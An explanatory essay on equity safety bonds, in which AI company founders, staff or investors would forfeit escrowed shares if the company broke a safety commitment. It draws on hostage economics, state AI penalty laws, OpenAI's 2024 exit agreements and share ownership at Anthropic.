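# Forfeitable equity as a safety bond for AI developers

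## What an equity safety bond is and what it can do

An equity safety bond is an agreement by a shareholder in an AI company to forfeit some of their shares if the company breaks a stated safety commitment, such as testing a model before release or halting a training run when the model shows a dangerous ability. "Bond" here means something valuable put up as a guarantee, not a form of debt. Founders, employees and investors could put up shares in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

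### Shares, and the ways of losing them

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, so its value depends on the company's value. Technology start-ups pay their staff partly in shares, which they hand over gradually so that people stay.

Suppose an engineer joins such a company and receives a grant of 4,800 shares that vest, or become hers, over four years. On a common schedule, nothing vests during the first year, 1,200 shares vest on the first anniversary, and 100 more vest each month after that. If she leaves after 30 months, she keeps the 3,000 shares that have vested and forfeits the other 1,800. Nobody has to take those 1,800 shares back from her, because she never owned them. At $50 a share, she keeps $150,000 and gives up $90,000.

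Suppose she had also agreed to put 1,000 of her vested shares in escrow. A third party, such as a trust company, would hold them and either release them to her or surrender them, according to written conditions. She could then forfeit those shares too. The remaining 2,000 are in her own account, so the company would need a clawback, which is a right to recover shares or money that someone has already received. Forfeiture is much easier to carry out because the holder cannot yet sell the shares. With a clawback, the company has to pursue someone who may have sold them, spent the proceeds and hired a lawyer to contest the claim.

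### The five parts of a bond

Suppose a founder owns 2% of a $100 billion company, a stake worth $2 billion. She places a quarter of her shares, worth $500 million, in escrow for five years. Under the agreement, the company will not release a model until an outside evaluator has completed the tests in the company's published safety framework. If an arbitration panel finds that the company released one anyway, the escrow agent transfers the escrowed shares to a medical charity. If five years pass without such a finding, she gets them back.

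Anyone drafting or judging a bond has to settle the same five things:

- the pledgor, meaning the person or body whose shares are at stake (the founder);
- the holding arrangement, which keeps the shares within reach (escrow for five years);
- the size of the stake (a quarter of her holding);
- the trigger, meaning the event, defined in advance, that causes forfeiture (a release without the tests, as found by the panel);
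- the recipient of the forfeited shares (the charity).

### Why a stake can make a promise believable

Economists call a stake of this kind a hostage, after the children whom rulers handed over to guarantee treaties. In the standard account, *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson asked how firms can rely on each other's promises when one of them has to spend money first.

In Williamson's model, a buyer orders a good from a supplier, who must first buy equipment that is useful only for that order. The buyer later learns what the good is worth to it and may then cancel. To apply his algebra to illustrative numbers, suppose the good is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the buyer, the equipment costs $10, and making the good costs another $20. Once the supplier has bought the equipment, the two firms together gain from delivery whenever the good is worth more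 than $20 to the buyer.

If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover the $10 from the orders that go through. Its break-even price p then satisfies

p = 20 + 10 / (1 − p/100),

which comes to about $35.50. At that price the buyer cancels whenever the good is worth less than $35.50 to it, so the two firms throw away every useful delivery between $20 and $35.50.

Now suppose the buyer posts $10, which goes to the supplier if the buyer cancels. The supplier no longer fears cancellation and breaks even at a price of $30. Because cancelling would lose the buyer $10, it takes delivery whenever the good is worth more than $20, as both parties would want. The buyer's expected gain per order rises from about $20.80 to $22, while the supplier breaks even in both cases. The party that posts the hostage therefore profits from it by getting better terms.

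This is the part of the model that carries over least well to AI. A supplier can offer a lower price to a buyer who posts a bond, but the public has no similar way to reward a founder. Better terms would have to come from researchers who agree to join or stay, customers who need assurance, a regulator that gives credit for the pledge, or a rival that makes a matching one. If nobody offers such terms, a founder has little selfish reason to volunteer.

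A founder's willingness to pledge shares may still help outsiders judge whether she expects her company to keep its commitment. If she does, she gives up little beyond the freedom to sell the shares for a while, whereas a founder who expects to break the commitment risks losing them. Her willingness is less informative if a founder who expects to break the commitment would be confident that nobody will catch her.

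The simple model also assumes that the supplier receives the full $10. Anyone who collects on a broken promise has a reason to cause the breach, or to allege one on a technicality. Parisi (2017), in a dictionary of law and economics, gives the usual remedy under the heading "ugly princess". A besieged king who has to surrender a daughter hands over the less attractive one, so that her captors are less inclined to make off with her. A hostage in this sense is worth a lot to the giver and little or nothing to the taker, whereas both sides value collateral about equally. Parisi's commercial example is the golden parachute, the payment an employer promises to a worker in case of dismissal. If it is too generous, the worker may try to get fired.

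Shares appear to fail this test because they are worth about as much to anyone who can sell them as to the founder who pledged them, which makes them collateral by nature. They become a hostage in the useful sense if the recipient has no part in deciding whether a breach took place. In the example above, the panel decides and the charity collects. If the same body did both, it would have an incentive to declare breaches that hadn't happened.

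A hostage can also fail as security because its holder misjudges the situation. In *The Hostage Problem*, David Friedman tells how King Stephen of England held a son of the nobleman John Marshal as security for a truce. John used the truce to prepare his castle for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and could father more. Stephen had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father, and he could not bring himself to carry out the threat. Both errors are possible with shares. Half a billion dollars may matter little to a founder who has ten billion elsewhere, and a board may be unwilling to take a popular chief executive's shares. An escrow agent who must follow written conditions provides some protection against the board's reluctance, but doesn't help if the shares matter too little to the founder.

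### Why shares rather than fines or cash

Cash would make a simpler bond, but one reason to use shares is that founders and early employees of the successful AI companies probably hold most of their wealth in them. This is an inference from how start-ups pay people, and the proportion will differ a good deal from person to person, especially where staff have already been able to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that a start-up's common stock typically belongs to founders and employees, and its preferred stock to investors.

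The same chapter gives a second reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both built structures to protect their boards from profit-seeking shareholders, but they also gave large financial stakes to employees and corporate partners, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and he was back within days. On this reading, insiders' equity itself pulls a company away from its safety mission. A bond would make insiders forfeit the shares they had pledged if the company committed a breach. It would change behaviour only where the expected loss of shares outweighs the expected gain from the breach, and unpledged shares would still pull the other way.

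The third reason is limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts with their own property. People who win a judgment against an AI company can collect from the company's assets but not from the founder's house, savings or shares, which belong to her. A bond lets her give up part of that protection, for a stated amount and a stated event.

Fines, by contrast, fall on the company and are currently small. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute, as reproduced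 in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and gives private parties no right to sue. Both laws penalise a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, which is the kind of promise a bond would back.

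A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue that brings a company under the California rule. It is also a thousandth of the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, which the statute, as given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or by more than $1 billion in damage. Because the fine is spread across all shareholders, the founder with 2% bears $20,000 of it, while the bond in the example exposes her to a loss 25,000 times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the bond's advantage, since several violations can bring several fines and a company that causes harm may also face ordinary lawsuits. But for a company of this size, the statutory fine for breaking its own safety framework is close to nothing.

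Legislators have considered much larger penalties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a $1 billion training run could have led to a penalty of $100 million and then $300 million. New York's law originally provided for penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but amendments in 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Regulation may be getting stricter in other ways. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers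 and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, but it did not list higher fines.

### Deterring a breach and paying the victims

The main weakness of shares is that they lose their value in the event people most fear. If a catastrophe ruins the company, the founder's $500 million stake may be worth almost nothing when the victims need it. Even at full value, it would cover only a small fraction of the harm. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, and argues that no AI company could cover a loss on that scale alone. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Its liability stops at what it can pay, so it has too little reason to take care, and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

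A bond does not help victims, but it can strengthen the incentive to take care, though only if it is triggered by the breach rather than by the disaster that may follow. Suppose the founder with $2 billion in shares skips the safety tests, creating a 1% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the company. Without a bond, her expected loss is already $20 million. A bond that pays out only after a catastrophe adds nothing, since the pledged shares would already be worthless. A bond that pays out whenever the company skips the tests adds close to $250 million, if there is an even chance that the panel finds out while the shares still have their value. Nearly all of the deterrence comes from cases in which someone notices the breach and no disaster has happened.

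Money for victims has to come from assets that keep their value when the company fails. Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers jointly cover whatever the responsible one cannot pay, each in proportion to its riskiness, much as American insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. Insurance is another possible source. Either could operate alongside an equity safety bond, but the bond would still be needed, because a founder whose company has insurance or peers who will pay still needs a personal reason to keep the commitment.

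### Whether anyone has done it

A search of public sources found no frontier developer that has posted an equity safety bond, and no detailed published proposal for one. Such a bond may still exist, since a founder or an investor could have signed one privately.

The best-known structural safeguards at these companies work differently from a bond. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examines three that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted: giving control to outsiders with no financial interest, capping profits, and choosing a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest. The profit cap is the most similar to a bond because it also affects what shareholders can earn. But a cap applies whether the company is careful or reckless, whereas the pledgor of a bond loses her shares only if the company breaks its word. The closest thing to forfeitable equity that a frontier developer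 is known to have used is OpenAI's exit agreements, which were unrelated to safety commitments and put departing employees' vested equity at risk to keep them from criticising the company.

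## What OpenAI's exit agreements showed about threatening people's shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a contract that banned them for life from disparaging the company. The contract also required them to keep its terms secret. After the news site Vox revealed the practice, OpenAI dropped the threat within a week and said it had never carried it out.

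OpenAI's exit agreements had almost the opposite purpose from a safety bond, but they are one of the few cases that show how people at an AI company behave when someone threatens a large part of their wealth, and how long a company can keep up such a threat.

### The terms

OpenAI's employees owned "units" in a holding company rather than ordinary shares. The units gave them a right to part of OpenAI's profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the holding companies, set the common four-year vesting schedule described earlier.

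Under the same contract, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, a promise not to sue the company over anything that had happened so far. If they did not sign, the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones. Employers often ask departing employees for such a release, but they usually offer severance pay in return. The release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left most of the wording to OpenAI, with only a few limits on what it could demand.

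OpenAI used this freedom to ask for much more than a promise not to sue. The General Release that OpenAI (2024) sent to leavers included these terms:

- The employee would not make disparaging statements to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date.
- The employee would keep the terms secret forever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
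- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.
- The offer lapsed after seven days.

In exchange, the employee kept the units that had already vested and received nothing else.

Because of the two deadlines, someone who spent two weeks looking for a lawyer would let the offer lapse and then depend on OpenAI to send a new one before the 60 days ran out.

The ban on criticism did not cover rights that employees cannot sign away under labour law, such as acting together with colleagues over working conditions. Leavers could also still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money they might have received if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. A careful lawyer could have found some room in these terms for a leaver to speak, but someone with a week to decide may not have had a lawyer.

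The holding company's contract also let OpenAI remove a member if it judged in good faith that keeping that person would be "materially adverse" to its interests. OpenAI could then cut the person's units to zero at its own discretion. Vox later described this power as covering any employee the company dismissed. The contract was slightly narrower, because dismissal alone was not enough, but "materially adverse" is so broad that it would probably have covered a prominent critic.

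The company could also buy a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value, which would have ended the person's share in later growth. Finally, the company's manager, another OpenAI entity, decided who could sell units in a tender offer, how many and at what price.

### Six days in May 2024

Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the exit agreement, broke the story on May 17 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement or later broke it, and that even admitting it existed would break it. The General Release that later became public forbids disclosing its terms and does not expressly forbid mentioning that it exists, though OpenAI used more than one version.

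Altman responded the next day, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He said that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

On May 22 Vox published leaked documents that made this account harder to believe. The letter telling departing employees they had to sign within 60 days to keep their units carried the names of Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and Diane Yoon, who ran the personnel department. The General Release had a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman had signed the holding company's contract in April 2023. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that he knew. That is plausible but unproven, since chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely. It is much less plausible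 that nobody in the leadership knew, because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence.

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story broke. But Vox found that OpenAI had recently been holding people to the seven-day deadline. When one departing employee asked that spring for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

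OpenAI backed down on May 23. In a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw, it said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, though a spokesperson made an exception for cases where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee.

The threat to cancel units stayed secret for about five years, and OpenAI withdrew it six days after it became public. Publicity was probably the main cause of the reversal, but pressure from current employees also helped. Vox reported a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, where they had just learned that the company could take shares they thought were theirs. OpenAI needed to keep these people, and six months earlier they had shown their power by threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI also gave up little if it had never cancelled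 anyone's units. And if Kwon was right that the team had already noticed the problem, OpenAI might have dropped the provision anyway, though perhaps more slowly and without releasing the people who had already signed.

### Who signed and who refused

Vox reported that most of the former employees gave in to the pressure. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay written soon afterwards, said that OpenAI had prevented hundreds of former employees from criticising it. Neither source states how many people received the agreement and how many signed it, so the compliance rate is unknown.

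A threat that OpenAI says it never carried out could still work. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested units and thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the company would cancel them. Refusing to sign has an expected cost of $200,000. In return, she keeps the freedom to make criticisms that would mostly benefit other people. If she has no criticism in mind, she gives up almost nothing by signing. The reported lack of cancellations is therefore compatible with either a very effective threat or a bluff, and departing employees had no safe way to find out which it was.

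It is harder to know how much criticism the agreements suppressed, because many people who signed would have stayed silent anyway, out of loyalty or because they had nothing bad to say. The secrecy clause meant that nobody outside could tell whether former employees were silent by choice or because of the agreement. The essay on canaries was an attempt to solve this problem. Its title refers to a method some technology companies have used to reveal secret government demands for customer data. They post a statement that they have never received such a demand, and take it down if they receive one.

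In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). Their filing would be good evidence that the old exit agreement had suppressed speech if most of them had signed it and waited to be released from it before speaking, but that isn't known. They were also objecting to a corporate restructuring that was still under way, so some of them may have had more to criticize in 2025.

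The best-known refusal came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing trust in its leadership. He declined to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he said he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

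The May 23 memo covered people who had not signed, so under its terms Kokotajlo kept his units. He didn't know he would keep them when he refused to sign, so his decision is a fair test of what he was willing to lose.

A large stake may not be enough to control the behaviour of someone with strong convictions. Kokotajlo cared strongly about the issue and refused to sign, even though refusing put more than four-fifths of his family's wealth at risk. A founder who believes that the world will be safer if her company reaches some capability first might similarly skip a test and accept the loss of her shares. We can't tell from one case how common such people are, but founders of AI companies seem more likely than most shareholders to have strong convictions about AI.

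### Owning shares that the company won't let you sell

Vox also described a former employee who declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him in later documents that if he did not sign, he would be ineligible for future tender offers or other chances to sell that it arranged "as a private company".

Being shut out of tender offers is a serious threat to someone who owns shares in a private company, because there is no stock exchange on which to sell them. A notice from OpenAI (2025) states that any transfer of its equity without its written consent, including a pledge, is void. An employee shut out of tender offers would still own the units but could not use them to buy a house, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

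Exclusion from sales is a weaker penalty than cancellation. As worded, it applied only while the company was private, so the holder could hope to sell after a stock market listing. He would lose years of access to the money and risk the units falling in value before then. How much that matters depends on how soon he needs the money and how much else he owns. Vox did not report whether this man eventually signed, so it is not known whether the threat worked. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but did not say who was allowed to sell.

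OpenAI's promise of May 23 concerned cancelling units, so it did not settle the rules on sales. OpenAI changed those rules about a month later, telling shareholders that current and former employees would be able to take part in sales equally, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

The next large sale fell somewhat short of that. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, described a December 2024 tender offer in which the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. About $2 billion was eligible for sale. Current employees were each guaranteed the chance to sell up to $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million and could sell more only if there was room. If everyone had sold all they could, the whole $400 million shortfall would have fallen on former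 employees. These terms were still better than those of earlier tender offers, which had penalised people who joined competitors.

By October 2025 the amounts had grown. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion in shares, with about 75 of them selling the maximum of $30 million each. Excluding someone from a single sale can now keep them from more money than most people earn in a lifetime. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about what would happen to his locked-up vested equity because "it's this huge proportion of my net worth."

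OpenAI's shareholders cannot pledge their equity without the company's consent, so a founder or employee there could not set up a bond alone. A company that controls who can sell shares could also undermine a bond without touching the escrowed shares, for example by giving a pledgor an unusually generous allocation in the next tender offer to make up for what she might lose.

### Regulators, senators and the current terms

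In July 2024, after the memo, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. They objected, among other things, that departing staff had to give up the rewards whistleblowers can receive. The General Release allows departing staff to give agencies information, but next to that clause is a broad waiver of money from agency proceedings, an attempt to remove one reason for reporting.

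Five senators wrote to Altman the same month, asking him, among other things, to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Both interventions came after OpenAI had withdrawn the threat in May, so neither can explain why it did so.

OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. No copy of the papers it used in 2025 and 2026 appears to be public, so outsiders have to rely on that statement and on published accounts of later share sales.

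OpenAI has also made it easier for new employees to acquire shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company cut the minimum time before equity vests from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish the minimum. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer. If companies compete for staff by vesting shares sooner, new employees will have fewer unvested shares, which are the easiest kind to forfeit.

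### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any equity vested (Mills, 2026). If his grant vested evenly over four years, which is common but not confirmed in his case, staying two more months would have given him an eighth of it.

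Coxon's loss differed from the one Kokotajlo faced. He resigned before his shares vested, as anyone who leaves a start-up early might, and Anthropic neither threatened him nor made his shares depend on what he said. The case is therefore poor evidence about threats. It shows only that the prospect of vesting in two months was not enough to keep one worried researcher in his job.

Coxon's case is more informative about credibility. He presented the loss as a reason to believe him: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." A safety bond relies on similar reasoning. The signal was imperfect because Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and a rival of Anthropic. But his warning was about the whole industry, so it is hard to see how he meant it to raise the value of his OpenAI shares.

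His sacrifice also made his warning more believable, but no more specific. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors and that he feared what competitive pressure would do in future. This would not have been grounds for forfeiting a bond, because he did not allege that the company had broken any commitment.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger presumably owns a good deal of Anthropic equity. If so, holding valuable shares is not enough alone to keep people quiet, and much of the force of OpenAI's agreements came from the condition attached to the shares.

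### How far the lessons carry over to a safety bond

The table compares OpenAI's exit terms with the founder's bond described earlier.

| | OpenAI's exit terms | The founder's bond |
|---|---|---|
| Whose shares | Departing employees' | A founder's |
| How much | All vested units | A quarter of her holding |
| Trigger | Refusing to sign, or later breaking the agreement | Releasing a model without the promised tests |
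| Who decides | The company if someone refuses to sign; an arbitrator if it alleges a later breach | An arbitration panel |
| Who gains | Probably the other unit holders | A medical charity |
| Are the terms public? | No | Yes, if the bond is to reassure outsiders |

OpenAI wrote the release, set the deadline and decided whether someone had failed to sign. Cancelling one person's units would probably also have made everyone else's more valuable. A bond has to avoid this conflict of interest, which is a reason to keep the decision away from the company. The wording was also vague. When employees received their units, they agreed to sign a release if they left, but they learned its terms only when they were leaving. People who pledge shares should be able to read all the conditions for forfeiture beforehand.

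The episode suggests that a company will find it hard to take shares from staff it needs to keep, even if a contract allows it. The speed of the reversal doesn't show that any threat to vested shares will collapse once people hear about it. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", but people were objecting to a secret condition, imposed on departing employees, that protected the company's reputation. A founder who publicly volunteers her own shares to support a safety promise would be in a very different position.

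A larger difference is how much control the threatened person has. A former employee decides alone whether to criticise the company, so if she has $1 million at stake, the whole amount depends on her choice. A current employee has far less control over whether the company tests a model properly. Suppose she also has $1 million at stake, every breach leads to forfeiture, and arguing for the test lowers the chance of a breach by one percentage point. Speaking up would then save her only $10,000 on average. The silence of OpenAI's former employees is therefore weak evidence that the same stakes would change a company's safety decisions.

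A bond could discourage the people best placed to reveal a breach from reporting it. Suppose an engineer with $500,000 in pledged shares learns that her company skipped a required test. If she reports it and the panel agrees, she loses them. If she keeps quiet, she may get her shares back when the bond expires. She would have a financial reason to stay silent, as OpenAI's former employees did, even without a non-disparagement clause. A bond that includes employees' shares should therefore return them to anyone who reports the breach and did not take part in it.

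## Choosing whose shares to put at stake

A bond discourages a breach only if the pledgor can influence the decision, would otherwise gain from the breach, and would be hurt by losing the shares. Without influence, she would lose her shares because of other people's choices. If she would gain nothing from a breach, she has no temptation for the bond to offset.

Founders who still run their company come closest to meeting all three conditions. Employees, investors and the company itself each fall short on at least one, although the company can put up far more than anyone else.

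### Founders and executives

Anthropic's founders are the best-documented example, because the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and had to disclose who owned it. Each of the seven held about 240 million Class A (ordinary) shares and sold about 1.4% of them in the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the listing price. That implies each founder's whole stake was worth about $20 billion, or 1.3% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. If skipping a safety test raised the company's value by 1%, each founder would be about $200 million richer on paper.

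The founders also have unusual control. Together they own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Founder LLC votes as a majority of its members choose, so any four founders can decide its vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders will still largely run Anthropic and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

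One founder's pledge would therefore cover one vote in seven. If four founders pledged shares, no majority could form without at least one of them. But managers, not shareholders, decide whether to release a model, so a bond should start with the shares of whoever approves releases.

Anthropic's founders could forfeit 98% of the Class A shares they held at the listing and keep their voting control. The Class F share carries no claim on the company's value, and the founders' votes do not depend on how much stock they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. But founders must keep 2% of those Class A shares to stay in Founder LLC, World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports. For someone who already has more money than they can spend, losing the vote might hurt more than losing the shares. A bond could put the vote at risk only if it took more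 than 98% of the shares or if the company changed Founder LLC's membership rules.

Executives who joined later may own few shares outright. Financial Express reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, owns 153,960 shares. The rest of his disclosed holding of about 9.5 million shares consists of options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. A bond for such an executive would have to cover options as well as shares.

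Other executives have interests outside the company they run. Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion start-up Helion and the online forum Reddit. Such an executive may gain from a breach in ways that forfeiting shares in the AI company wouldn't offset. The executive could instead pledge shares in the other companies, which would also be more likely to keep their value if the AI company failed.

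### Founders who plan to give their shares away

The Anthropic founders' promise to donate most of their equity makes it harder to tell whether forfeiture would hurt them. A founder with $20 billion in shares might intend to give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. She puts $5 billion of the shares into the bond, and after a breach they go to a charity named in it. If she counts them towards her promise, she donates another $11 billion and still keeps $4 billion. If she gives away 80% of the remaining $15 billion, she keeps $3 billion. Either way, the forfeiture costs her at most $1 billion of the money she meant to keep.

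She does lose the choice of where the rest goes, which may matter a great deal to her. An extra billion does little for the comfort of someone who already has three, but it can still pay for a lot of malaria treatment. According to KSL, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were already discussing which charitable causes do the most good when they were doctoral students. Donors like these might mind losing control of $4 billion in gifts more than other billionaires would mind losing $4 billion of their own. But the bond would barely deter a founder if it sent the shares to a charity she would have supported anyway, so the choice of recipient matters especially when the pledgor is a philanthropist.

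If a founder pledged only the 20% of her shares that she intends to keep and then forfeited some of them, she could make up the loss by donating less. Shares are interchangeable, and Anthropic describes the donation promises in its prospectus as voluntary and revocable, World Journal reports.

Donations also reduce the number of shares available to pledge. Amodei can vote about 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities from which a donor recommends grants. He cannot pledge those shares, because the funds own them. Founders who want to both make large gifts and post a bond should put the bonded shares in escrow before donating.

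### Employees

Employees who own shares gain from a breach too, and the revolt at OpenAI over Altman's dismissal showed how powerful they can be together. While he was out, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After he returned, a sale went ahead in February 2024 that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Staff may have wanted him back for other reasons, such as loyalty, but many also had a lot of money at stake.

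The chapter considers paying staff in performance share units so that their equity doesn't pull them away from safety. These units turn into more or fewer shares after about three years, depending on whether the company has met its safety goals. One drawback is that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it gains great influence over people's pay. Another is that some dangers may appear only many years later, and recruits won't want to wait that long for their shares.

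A bond that covered employees would also suffer from free-riding, because employees have power mainly as a group. In the earlier example, arguing for a safety test saved an employee with $1 million at stake only $10,000 on average. If 2,000 employees each have $1 million at stake, her argument saves the group $20 million on average, but her share is still $10,000 and she bears the whole risk to her career. Each employee would rather let someone else speak up. Doubling everyone's stake would raise her share to only $20,000.

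Forfeiture would also be a collective punishment. An engineer on the billing system would lose shares because someone in another department skipped a test. But there is a serious case for punishing groups. The law professor John Coffee (2022) proposes that courts let convicted corporations give senior executives only a modest amount of share-based pay during probation. He compares this to frankpledge, the medieval English system in which members of a group answered for each other's crimes. Executives outside an offender's chain of command normally have little reason to interfere, but they would have one if their own pay depended on it. Coffee wouldn't make the penalty automatic. A court might first have to find that the company's compliance system was substandard or that managers had foreseen the risk.

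Coffee answers the objection that good executives would leave by arguing that their skills are worth most to their current employer and that other companies may be suspicious of anyone who worked for a convicted company. This argument is much less convincing for AI researchers. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Microsoft assured all of OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them. A company that required its staff to pledge shares while its rivals did not would probably have to pay them more or lose some of them. The people most likely to leave would be those who think the dangers are exaggerated, and they might join a less careful competitor.

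Coffee limits his penalty to senior executives. A bond should probably also cover only senior executives, or at most add the few people below them who run the training and testing of models.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some employees judge whether a model is safe enough to build or release. If they receive much of their pay in shares, recommending a stop may cost them a lot of money. One proposal is to pay them entirely in cash, which a large developer could afford. If 50 evaluators each receive $600,000 a year in shares, replacing those shares with cash would cost $30 million a year. Mint reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash in June 2026.

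Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, favours paying evaluators in cash but has given what he considers the strongest objection to it. An evaluator with shares stands to lose money by raising an alarm, so others have more reason to believe her. Colleagues may also accept an unwelcome verdict more readily from someone who is paid as they are and seems to be on their side. The choice depends partly on why warnings fail. Cash removes the motive to keep quiet to protect equity, but shares may help if evaluators speak and nobody listens.

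A bond strengthens the case for cash. An arbitration panel can check whether the promised tests took place, so it has less need to judge an evaluator's sincerity by what she has given up. Pledged shares would also give her a reason to stay silent about a breach, as described earlier, unless the bond protected people who report one.

### Investors

Venture capital funds invest mainly for a financial return, and they have reason to welcome risk because one or two great successes can pay for many failures. They often also have influence through seats on a start-up's board.

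But a fund can't freely pledge its shares. Most of the money it invests belongs to its backers, such as pension funds and universities, and its managers have a duty to look after the backers' interests. Pledging shares to back a public promise would be hard to reconcile with that duty unless the backers agreed or the fund received something in return, such as a lower price for its shares. The managers usually receive part of the profits, often about a fifth. They could pledge that instead, which would also put any loss on the people who deal with the company.

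The other large investors are technology companies. Deals involving corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, through mid-October. Weiss doubts that shares matter very much to these companies. In a survey he cites of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to a start-up's technology. A strategic investor can sometimes get what it wanted even when the start-up struggles. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each hired staff and licensed technology from a struggling start-up instead of buying it.

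A shareholder can also profit from an AI developer by selling to it. Anthropic is due to pay Google and Amazon, which have both invested in it, about $110 billion each for computing power, according to Mint. Forfeiting their shares would not stop those payments.

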